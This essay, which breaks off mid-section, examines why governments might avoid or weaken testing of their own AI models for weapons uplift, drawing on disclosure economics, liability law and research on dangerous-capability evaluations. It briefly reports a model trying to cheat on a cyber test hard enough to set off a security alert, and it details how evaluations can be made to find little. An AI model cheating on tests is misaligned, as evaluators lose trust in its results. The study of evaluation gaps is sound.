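# Strategic ignorance by states testing their own AI models for weapons uplift

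## What would a ban on AI help with weapons require a government to find out?

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to acquire information because having it would have unwanted consequences. People do this when they put off a medical test, and firms do it when they avoid asking how a supplier treats its workers. Governments may come to do it with artificial intelligence. Suppose an international rule, here called a weapons-assistance ban, prohibited developing or releasing AI models that materially help people make weapons of mass destruction or mount major cyberattacks. Each government would have to find out whether its own companies' models give such help. If it found that they did, it would have to restrict an industry it values, so it might prefer to test lightly or not at all.

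### What a test measures

A government that wanted to know whether a chatbot makes amateurs better at baking croissants could recruit forty people who have never baked one, give all of them a kitchen, cookbooks and the internet, and give half of them the chatbot as well. The difference in quality between the two groups' croissants is the chatbot's *uplift*. A chatbot that only repeats the cookbooks gives no uplift, because both groups already have them. For weapons, uplift means how much more progress a person or group can make towards a weapon with a model than with the other means available to them.

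The gap also depends on how hard the organisers try to find one. They could let each novice type a single vague question. Or they could have a pastry chef write the questions, let the chatbot examine photographs of the dough, and use a version that never declines to discuss butter. *Elicitation* is this effort to bring out the most a model can do, for example with tools, expert prompting or versions without refusals. (Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide an ability that is still there.)

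If both groups bake equally badly, the organisers have a *negative finding*, which in weapons testing means a result of no prohibited uplift. Its value depends on the quality of the elicitation. If the twenty novices with the chatbot each typed only one vague question, a government can learn very little from their bad croissants.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* why a company has to run experiments to learn what its own model can do. Developers do not write abilities into a model one by one. The abilities emerge in training, and some surprise the people who trained it. An ability can also go unnoticed until someone finds the right prompt. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its performance significantly.

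A developer also cannot safely extrapolate from a smaller model, since some abilities appear only at larger scale. Testing the finished product is not enough either. Shevlane and colleagues point out that results from a model that has already had safety training may reveal little about the underlying model. Users also find new ways to prompt the model and connect it to new tools after release.

One clear demonstration therefore shows that a model can do something, while repeated failures leave open whether the model lacks the ability or the testers lacked the skill. The 2023 paper predates most government testing, and its remark that outside auditing was under-developed describes that time, but this difference between successes and failures still holds.

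### Diplomacy on AI and weapons in December 2026

No treaty specifically bans AI help with weapons. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons, written decades before today's models, forbid states from helping others make those weapons, but neither requires a government to test a model.

The United States and China have at least agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made the agreement during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it the following week, according to an AFP report in The Standard. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The 2024 talks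 led to a joint position that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons.

The results since May are modest. Officials held a first session on AI as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington in late September then produced a standing dialogue and a channel for alerts about AI incidents. The American account, reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two results but uses the ordinary name.

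Neither result obliges anyone to test a model. Public statements also do not define a reportable incident, specify who would staff the channel or set out what should follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November. A government that discovered dangerous uplift in an unreleased model could not tell from those statements whether the discovery counted as a reportable incident.

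Testing was on the agenda in November, at least for the American side. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed that subject. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers how armies use AI and does not address what a company's model may help a member of the public build.

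BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. That phrase could cover anything from a hotline to a ban, and one financial news site is weak evidence for a commitment of that size. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

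Britain has proposed an agreement with wider membership, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which it wants to secure through the G20 group of large economies when it holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four guardrails for the compact: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The last comes closest to addressing weapons assistance, but it is only an aim. It doesn't prohibit any model or set a consequence for a bad test result.

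Campaigners have asked for more in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with means of enforcing them, and its warnings included engineered pandemics. That deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have no such agreement. Some analysts hoped the US-China dialogue would take up the idea. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite Paul Triolo's suggestion that the two governments define red lines on biosecurity and cyber operations, among other things, but consider it premature. They think red lines might come eventually, once a long exchange of technical information has restored some trust.

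### Is such a ban realistic?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (August 2026), James Lewis argues that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. News that American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria had prompted more such calls.

Lewis argues that Cold War arms control rested on shared fear. Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and had come close to another world war over Cuba. Lewis sees no comparable fear of AI. He judged China and Russia unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States, and thought China believed it could manage them without pausing development. An agreement without China would achieve little, and each additional participant makes agreement harder to reach. China might also negotiate to slow the Americans down. Lewis writes that in conventional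 arms talks, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Biological weapons are harder to check for because brewing equipment can also produce them, and earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries. Checking from a distance can also go wrong. The United States once bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work there. Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that better designs do not remove that difficulty.

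Part of this is already out of date. Within a month of the article, China had held a first session on AI with the United States and agreed to an incident channel. These steps fall far short of accepting a ban, but the best reply to Lewis is that governments can still do useful work on this danger without a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to share how it tests for a short list of risks, including help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to act on what it learns for its own reasons. Neither government gives up anything by keeping such help from terrorists. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the experts in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, similarly calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and favours narrow exchanges on matters such as safety evaluation.

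This answers the claim that nothing can be done, but it does not support a binding treaty, since MacCarthy and Schonander themselves reject one. Lewis is probably right that no ban is close.

His doubt about the danger is weaker. An uplift test could investigate whether a model helps with the hard parts of making or using a weapon, and anyone who assumes it doesn't is assuming a negative finding. But his remark about thresholds applies fully to AI. If a state's obligations depend on a test, it has a reason to argue for a test that its own models will pass. It would have the same reason under any looser arrangement in which a government suffers consequences for what it finds out about its own companies. A treaty makes those consequences explicit, so it is easier to reason about.

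### A hypothetical treaty

Suppose, then, that states adopt a weapons-assistance ban with three duties:

1. A state must not develop or release a prohibited model, meaning one that gives material uplift towards weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks.
2. It must prevent companies under its jurisdiction from doing so.
3. It must test models for such uplift and report the results to the other parties.

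A positive finding, a result that shows prohibited uplift, is the *trigger* for further obligations. The state must then restrict the model by stopping its release or limiting who can use it, notify the other parties, and see to safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model. Shevlane and colleagues already recommended that policymakers set up formal reporting of test results and make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed.

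To carry out these duties, a government would need to know which models exist, including any that a company uses only internally. For each model, it would also need test results obtained with strong elicitation, which requires more access than an ordinary customer has. Shevlane and colleagues say there is no substitute for a developer's own testing, because its staff know the model's design and can access parts of the system that outsiders cannot. The government would therefore depend on testing by a company that stands to lose if its model is found to help with weapons.

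The treaty would also need to define "other means available". If a rival's model already gives everyone the same dangerous help, a second model gives no uplift on a literal reading of that phrase. To prevent the first violation from making all the later ones permissible, the treaty would have to set a baseline, perhaps what people can do without any AI model of this kind.

Open models have to be tested before release, because a finding of weapons uplift afterwards comes too late to restrict much. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards after a bad result. It cannot do that with an open model, which users download and alter without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all of China's models are open and that American policy encourages open models too. Even a model tested before release may need another test after a significant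 update or when it is given new tools.

### Four kinds of conduct that look alike

*Outside discovery* occurs when someone other than the responsible state exposes a model's uplift. For example, a company in a state party that has never reported a positive finding might release a model, and a year later a foreign university might show that the model gives real help with a dangerous pathogen. The other parties would want to know how the state missed it, and four different explanations would fit the evidence they have.

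The state may never have tested the model. It may have done only *thin testing*, whose scope, effort or timing makes it unlikely to find uplift even if the model gives it. For example, officials might have asked the public version a few dozen questions and stopped when it refused. The state may have tested well, found uplift and hidden the result. Or it may have had nobody able to run a serious test.

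Burying the result is *concealment*, which means acquiring the information and then hiding it or reporting it falsely. If officials hide a positive finding, a leaked memo or a former employee could prove that they knew. Strategic ignorance avoids this risk, because if officials never ran the tests, there is no damaging result to leak. Officials who ran only thin tests are in an even better position, because they can produce a report that may accurately describe everything they did.

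The cases also differ in motive, which is harder to see. A government may skip a test because it fears the answer or because the ministry was short of staff. Shevlane and colleagues warn that test results, question sets and elicitation methods could help someone seeking a weapon, so a state can have a good reason to publish little even when it has tested thoroughly and found nothing.

If a state says it lacks the means to test its models, its response to an offer of help gives other parties some evidence of whether it wants to know the results. Britain has said it will open its AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and a government that accepts such help probably does want to know. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a government may have other reasons to object. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the Chinese experts writing in May, said China would not accept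 a passive place in risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone defines. A government could sincerely hold that position and also find it a convenient reason to remain ignorant of what its models can do.

A government may also be unable to test AI models because it has chosen not to acquire the means. A poor country with one small AI company may have no realistic way to test that company's model, but a country rich enough to host a leading developer can hire testers. If it declines to do so year after year, its inability to test is a form of strategic ignorance.

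## Why might a government prefer not to know?

A rich government that leaves its companies' models untested goes without information that could protect its own people. In return, it would not have to act under the hypothetical treaty, however dangerous the models were, because that duty would depend on a positive finding.

Not testing also protects a *national champion*, a company whose success a government treats as a national interest. A published finding that a model helps people make weapons could drive away the developer's customers and investors, and a foreign rival might take the lost business. The government would lose tax revenue and perhaps a supplier to its army. Much of this damage would occur even without a treaty, so a government with a national champion already has some reason not to test.

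The closest economic theory is about companies deciding whether to test a product when they would have to reveal any faults they found.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Suppose Ana wants to sell an old car that has a 30 per cent chance of hidden rust. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a sound car and $5,000 for a rusty one, which will still run for a few years. But if rust is put on record, the car must by law be scrapped, and Ana gets nothing. A garage offers to check the car for free.

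When Ana has to reveal the result, checking brings her $10,000 if the car is sound and nothing if it is rusty, or $7,000 on average. Buyers will pay $8,500 for an unchecked car, which is the average value of such cars, so she skips the check.

Now suppose the law lets Ana keep the result to herself. She can check the car, show buyers a good result and say nothing about a bad one. Every other seller can do the same, so buyers assume that a car without a certificate is rusty and offer $5,000 for it. Sellers therefore have their cars checked, and buyers learn which ones are sound.

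*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; journal version 1985) shows that mandatory disclosure can stop sellers from testing their products, even when testing is free. If the law punishes sellers who hide results, a seller who says she never tested is probably telling the truth, and buyers have reason to believe her. A treaty that punished concealment could have the same effect on governments. The other parties would have more reason to believe a government that said it had no positive finding, so the government would have less need to test to reassure them.

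Real tests cost money, and they cost some firms more than others. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes these costs in a model. If disclosure is voluntary, customers cannot tell whether a silent firm found a danger or never looked, so they buy less from it but do not assume the worst. A firm that tests can therefore advertise good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Mandatory disclosure stops firms from hiding bad results, which makes a test worth less to them, so fewer firms buy one.

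Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to acquire more. Their case for voluntary disclosure depends on the value of good news, because shoppers benefit from learning that a product is safer than they thought. That argument is weak for weapons testing, where the main purpose is to catch dangerous models. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also found mandatory disclosure desirable for sellers, although buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. A government reporting on its own company's model is more like a seller. The theory gives treaty drafters reason to worry that a duty to report could discourage testing, but not a good reason to drop that duty.

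An obvious remedy is to require the test as well as the report, as the hypothetical treaty does. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would do no harm if a regulator could perfectly control how much firms learn. But in practice regulators know too little to specify every useful test. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. Manufacturers can comply fully with these rules and still avoid learning about the risks that the required tests don't cover.

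The problem is worse if the party with something to lose chooses the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market where sellers choose what information to provide. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) say in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that AI companies have a similar incentive and may prefer evaluations that are too easy, because their models are then less likely to fail. Outside testers may also be lenient if companies prefer to hire lenient ones. Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments and philanthropists support separate work on evaluations as a check, but that check is weak if the government also wants the company's model to pass.

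### Liability for dangers that nobody has looked for

Liability law is in some ways a closer comparison than the used-car market, because a state that broke the treaty would face penalties. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) examined how liability rules affect people's willingness to find out how dangerous their activities are.

Under strict liability, a factory owner whose chemical tank may have corroded must pay for any spill, however careful she was. Skipping an inspection wouldn't reduce her liability, and she would learn from one whether a new tank is worth the money. Shavell found that strict liability gives people like her the right incentive to learn about the risk.

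Under a negligence rule, a factory pays for harm only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the law requires owners to replace a corroded tank only if they know about the corrosion. An owner who never inspects the tank then never has to replace it. A court could remove this advantage by treating failure to inspect as negligent too. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's conclusion that whether negligence rules lead people to learn enough depends on the details of the rule. A treaty whose obligations begin only with a positive finding resembles the rule that excuses owners who never inspect.

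Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make even free information unattractive. A cautious firm that does not know whether its activity is dangerous can insure at a price that averages the two possibilities. If it finds out first, it pays either the low price for a safe activity or the high price for a dangerous one, and it may dislike that gamble enough to prefer ignorance. The result applies less to states, because nobody sells insurance against diplomatic sanctions, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle say their analysis does not cover regulation with non-monetary penalties.

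Shavell's favourable result for strict liability also assumes that the factory pays when a spill happens. That is reasonable for spills, which are hard to hide. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considered crimes by employees, which may go undetected unless the company looks for them. American law traditionally held companies liable for such crimes even if they had tried to prevent them. A bank that monitors its traders will deter some fraud, but its records will also help prosecutors prove the fraud that remains.

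Suppose monitoring cuts frauds by a bank's traders from ten a year to four, but raises the number prosecutors discover from one to three. The bank then pays three fines instead of one, despite the fall in crime. A larger fine would make monitoring even less attractive. Arlen says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* that the old regime discouraged companies from doing what the authorities most needed them to do, which was to detect and report crime.

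Like fraud, a model's dangerous help with weapons could go unnoticed by outsiders for years, so the government's own tests may be the most likely way for the other parties to find out. A strict rule that punishes every discovered breach, whatever the state knew, could discourage testing if outsiders discovered few breaches on their own, though it would encourage testing if they discovered most of them.

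*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compared strict liability with rules that treat a company more leniently if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. It proposed a legal duty to look for crime, report it and cooperate with the authorities. A company that did all this would escape criminal liability but still face civil penalties. Some American states had gone further and given companies a legal privilege over their environmental audit reports. These state laws are evidence that lawmakers took the problem of deliberate ignorance seriously, but not of how many companies had avoided looking.

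Ignorance can be attractive even when nobody else would punish the person who learns the truth. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person who cannot trust her future self. For example, Beth wants to drink moderately for the rest of her life, but knows that each evening she will care too much about that evening's pleasure. Her belief that wine is fairly bad for her is just enough to restrain her. She declines a free medical test because it might show that wine does her little harm, and she would then drink more than she now wants to. In the model, choosing to stop learning early in this way leaves both her present and future selves better off than learning everything.

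A government might reason similarly. Ministers who want steady support for AI over twenty years may fear that one alarming result would cause a panic and a ban that they would later regret. But Beth bears the consequences of her own ignorance, whereas if a government leaves a dangerous AI model untested, much of the harm falls on the victims of an attack, who may live in another country. The model of Beth's choice helps explain why a government might choose ignorance, but its finding that everyone benefits does not apply.

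### Do people really avoid free information?

These theories predict that people will sometimes refuse free information. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In one version, a stranger received $1 if the participant chose A and $5 if the participant chose B, so the participant could give up $1 to help the stranger. In the other version, the stranger's payments were reversed, so A was better for both of them.

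Participants did not know which version they were playing, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. According to Grossman and Hua's review of this research, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), 44 per cent chose without looking. People in a comparison group, who knew from the start that a sacrifice would help the stranger, behaved more generously. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to others or to themselves.

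Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original result in a double-blind experiment, which suggests that participants were not choosing ignorance just to avoid the experimenters' disapproval. Laziness does not seem to fully explain the result either. Grossman and van der Weele, in *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, found that many people look at the information after they have made an ethical choice, though not before. Some participants even paid to stay ignorant.

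The result has held up well across many experiments. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), which combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid this information than when experimenters provided it.

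Grossman and Hua looked at 14 studies that used the same basic game and found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. People look more often when information is cheaper or when being fair costs them less, and less often under time pressure. The default also matters. In one experiment by Grossman, ignorance was common when people had to act to see the information. It fell when they had to choose between looking and not looking, and fell further when they would see the information unless they declined. Some of the people who did not look were probably inattentive, so the average of 40 per cent is too high an estimate of *deliberate* ignorance in these games.

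These percentages are a poor basis for predicting how many governments would avoid testing. They come from people dividing small sums with strangers, and a state does not have a self-image as a person does. Governments also employ intelligence officers whose job is to find unwelcome information, and they face years of scrutiny from foreign governments.

The experiments are more useful as evidence about officials. A minister may expect less blame for a danger she had never heard of than for one described in a report on her desk. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance still gave people some protection from blame. Defaults may matter in government too. If every new model were tested automatically, an official who wanted to avoid the result would have to cancel the test, and others might ask why.

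The economic models apply more directly to states because they depend on costs and penalties, which governments face. Their main weakness is that they treat the decision-maker as a single person. A trade ministry may want an AI model on the market while a health ministry worries about engineered disease, and whether the government tests it may depend on which ministry controls the testing budget.

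### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the incentive could work for a government under the hypothetical treaty. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The government's average payoff is:

Payoff = −t − pd(C − V) − p(1 − d)qL

The letters have these meanings:

- **p** is the chance that the model gives prohibited uplift, here 0.3.
- **d** is the chance that a test finds the uplift if it exists.
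- **t** is the cost of the test.
- **C** is the cost of the obligations that a positive finding triggers, including the damage to the national champion, here 100.
- **V** is the security value of knowing about the uplift, here 20.
- **q** is the chance of outside discovery if the test has not found the uplift, here 0.2.
- **L** is the penalty after outside discovery, here 150.

The formula assumes that the government reports whatever it finds and that tests never give false alarms. It includes only the government's own gains and losses, so it leaves out harm to people in other countries.

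Suppose the government does not test. There is a 30 per cent chance that the model gives uplift and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance that an outsider exposes it. The government therefore has a 6 per cent chance of losing 150, an expected loss of 9.

A thorough test costs 2 and finds 90 per cent of uplift. It gives the government a 27 per cent chance of a positive finding, which would create obligations with a burden of 100 but bring security worth 20. The average loss from such a finding is therefore 21.6. The small risk that the test misses the uplift and an outsider finds it adds another 0.9 to the average loss. A thin test costs only 0.2 and finds 10 per cent of uplift.

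| Policy | Cost of test | Average effect of a positive finding | Average cost of outside discovery | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Thin test, reported | −0.2 | −2.4 | −8.1 | −10.7 |
| Thorough test, reported | −2.0 | −21.6 | −0.9 | −24.5 |

The government does best by not testing, mainly because of what a test might find rather than the price of the test. If the model gives uplift and the government finds out, it loses 80 after subtracting the security value of knowing. If it doesn't find out, it loses only 30 on average, because outsiders will probably never notice. Each real danger it finds therefore leaves it 50 worse off than missing that danger would. A better test finds more of these dangers, so the government loses more by running it.

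If the government put the chance of uplift at 5 per cent instead of 30 per cent, it would expect smaller losses from all three policies, but not testing would still rank first and thorough testing last.

If the government put the security value of the knowledge much higher, at 80, a thorough, reported test would score −8.3 and beat not testing. A government that seriously feared an attack on its own cities might well value the knowledge that highly. Ministers who thought that terrorists would attack somewhere else, or that the model added little to what terrorists could already do, would value it less.

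A thin test ranks below not testing because the formula includes no benefit for testing in itself. The hypothetical treaty does require testing, however. If the formula included a penalty of more than 1.7 for breaking that duty, a thin test would become the government's best choice among the three.

### Would a state test in secret instead?

The most serious objection to the idea that states would choose ignorance is that a government could test thoroughly, use what it learned for its own defence and tell the other parties nothing. It has strong reasons to know whether terrorists could use a domestic model against its own population, and its intelligence services are experienced at keeping secrets.

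The numbers support the objection. A thorough secret test lowers the government's payoff by 2. It has a 27 per cent chance of finding uplift, in which case the government gains security worth 20 without taking on the obligations, so the average gain is 5.4. Because the model stays on the market, the average loss from outside discovery remains 9. The total is −5.6, compared with −9 for not testing, so a government facing these numbers would choose to test and conceal the result rather than remain ignorant.

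That calculation assumes that the penalty for outside discovery is the same whether or not the government knew about the breach. Suppose instead that the penalty is 250 if the other parties can show that the government knew, and still 150 if they cannot, and that outside discovery always reveals any such knowledge. The average penalty from outside discovery after a secret test then rises to 14.4, and the payoff from secret testing falls to −11.0, below the −9 from not testing. With the other numbers unchanged, not testing is the better choice once the penalty for proven knowledge exceeds about 213.

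Leaks can have the same effect without any extra penalty. If the documents and witnesses from a secret test raise the chance that outsiders learn of the uplift from 20 per cent to more than about 28 per cent, the government does better not to test. A very thorough test may also need more people, which makes the secret harder to keep. Polinsky and Shavell make a related assumption in their model of product risks, that the authorities can at least sometimes determine what a firm knows, since otherwise they could not enforce a duty to disclose.

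If a government can test in secret, strategic ignorance benefits it only when proven knowledge brings a heavier penalty or when secrets are likely to leak. A government would also skip a secret test if it valued the knowledge at less than about 7, because the test would cost more than the knowledge was worth. But that government is merely saving money, and would gladly accept the answer for free.

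Even a heavy penalty for proven knowledge may not make a government prefer ignorance, because it can act on what it secretly learns. It might quietly ask the company to filter dangerous requests. Suppose this takes 10 off the government's score and halves the chance that an outsider exposes uplift that the secret test found. The secret test then scores about −7, which beats not testing even with the penalty of 250. The government would still be breaking its duty to report, but the public would be safer than if it had never tested. A company cannot filter requests to an open model that users have already downloaded, so ignorance is likely to be more tempting for open models.

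A government may also keep test results from some of its own offices. An intelligence service could test a model thoroughly and withhold the result from the ministry that files reports under the treaty. Even if the test found weapons uplift, the ministry could then say honestly that it knew of no such finding.

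## How can a test be set up to find little?

A government that wants to avoid a damaging result can order a test that will probably find nothing and then publish an honest account of it. It does not have to keep testers away from the model or hide their report from a ministry. In the worked example, the thorough test found 90 per cent of uplift and the thin test only 10 per cent.

A test can become this poor through several separate decisions. Testers must decide which weapons to cover, how thoroughly to probe the model, whether to test a version without refusals, whom to recruit, where to set the pass mark, when to test and how much to spend. Suppose a perfect test would always find the uplift, and each of these seven decisions cuts the remaining chance of finding it by 30 per cent. The finished test would find it only about 8 per cent of the time, even though an official could defend each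 decision on its own.

### Why testing gives only a lower bound

A model may fail a test only because the testers lacked skill, so testing can show the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divide danger into levels from 0 to 10. Testers have some rate of detecting danger at each level, and their estimate is the highest level at which they detect any. If there are no false alarms, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

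Now suppose an AI model has climbed past a danger threshold. The chance that testers miss this is:

Chance of missing = e^(−R)

Here R is the sum of the detection rates for the levels above the threshold, up to the model's true position. If the threshold is at 5, the model has reached 10 and the detection rate is 0.5 at each level from 6 to 10, then R is 2.5 and the chance of missing the danger is about 8 per cent. If the testers run out of money at level 6 and the rate falls to 0.1 at levels 7 to 10, R is 0.9 and the chance rises to about 41 per cent.

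Bova and colleagues also moved the threshold up to the levels where testing was weak. The chance of missing the danger then exceeded 80 per cent, even for testers who were four times as good at the lower levels. A state could therefore run hundreds of excellent easy tests and learn almost nothing about the ability a treaty prohibits.

The detection rates in this calculation are invented, and real dangers cannot all be ranked on a single scale. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks the more practical question of how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose officials want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. If they try 520 prompts and get no harmful answers, the odds that they have the worse model fall only to 77 per cent of what they were. For more common harms, a clean result is much stronger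 evidence. If the two possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, 458 clean prompts would cut the odds to a tenth of what they were.

Skilled testers can learn more than unskilled ones from far fewer attempts. Suppose a team would get dangerous help from a dangerous model in nine of ten attempts, but from a safe model in only one of ten. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. A negative finding is weak evidence of safety unless the same procedure would probably have found a real danger. Testers can check this by trying the procedure on a model known to have the ability. If a report describes no such check, readers cannot tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak.

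### Which weapons, and how much effort?

A chemistry test will not reveal that a model helps with pathogens or attacks on computer networks. In the United States, the government's testing centre, CAISSI, formed a partnership with the company Scale AI in February 2025. Their first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale tried the benchmark on about 30 models.

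If a partnership has published a test for one kind of weapon and none for others, that alone is weak evidence of avoidance. A new programme can't test for everything at once, and only experts can write good questions. Governments also have reason to keep tests secret, because models can learn the answers to widely available ones. A gap is more suspicious if it lasts for years in the area where the national champion's models are strongest.

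Elicitation can greatly change a test's result even when the questions stay the same. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures how well AI models discover software flaws. When the model GLM-5.1 received feedback on its attempts, it passed 25 per cent of trials at low reasoning effort and 38 per cent at high effort. Without feedback, it passed 3 per cent at medium effort and 18 per cent at high effort. Each figure comes from only 60 trials, but a tester could truthfully report either 3 or 38 per cent for the same model.

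A larger token budget lets a model do more work on each task, but *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger one barely improved one model's score on a cyber benchmark. A small budget is therefore weak evidence of inadequate testing unless someone has shown that a larger one would have changed the result.

A better sign is a report that omits how the testers worked. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities without an account of the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that companies publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. A state may honestly fear that its elicitation methods would help someone misuse the model. It could still explain why its effort matches what an attacker would do, without giving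 the prompts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on this kind of explanation. One company got 50 per cent because it listed sensible methods but gave no evidence that they were thorough enough.

Ordinary mistakes can also produce a false negative. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally set up a cyber test that no model could solve. They noticed a problem because a model they were testing tried so hard to cheat that it set off a security alert. If it had given up, its failure could have looked like a lack of ability.

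### Which version of the model?

Testers who use only the public version of a model may be measuring its refusals. A determined user might get round them with clever prompts, remove them by further training, or steal a version that never had them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards.

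A test can find little if it measures only how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and not what the model knows. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a small comparison of four models. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests, so a test of refusals alone would have made them look about equally safe. But o1 scored 70 to 75 per cent on a quiz of related knowledge, and Gemini only 45 per cent. If both models lost their safeguards, o1 would probably be more dangerous.

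A knowledge test alone can overstate risk. GPT-4o scored about as well as o1 on the quiz but complied with half of the dangerous requests. *FUSE* (2026) gives the same warning and adds that refusal rates alone understate risk. A government that wanted a reassuring report could choose whichever measure made its company's model look safer.

Bowen and colleagues' review of practice in early 2025 found that Anthropic had reported only results from versions with few refusals and Google only results with safeguards in place, while OpenAI had reported both kinds for o1. Government and independent testers had mostly worked with safeguarded versions, perhaps because companies gave them nothing else. If so, a foreign institute or a charity has a good excuse, but the company's own government has a weaker one because it could pass a law requiring access.

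Whether a state tests a model with or without its safeguards may matter more for larger models. In the two model families that *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examined, the difference between the two versions grew with model size.

### Who takes part, and what counts as success?

An uplift test measures what people can do with a model, so its result depends on who takes part. Beginners may fail to ask useful questions or to notice wrong answers, while experts may need little help with standard tasks. If the pass mark is so high that almost everybody fails, the test will also show little difference between people who had a model and people who did not.

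The best example comes from researchers who were trying to get the right answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models without the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 served as the comparison group. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

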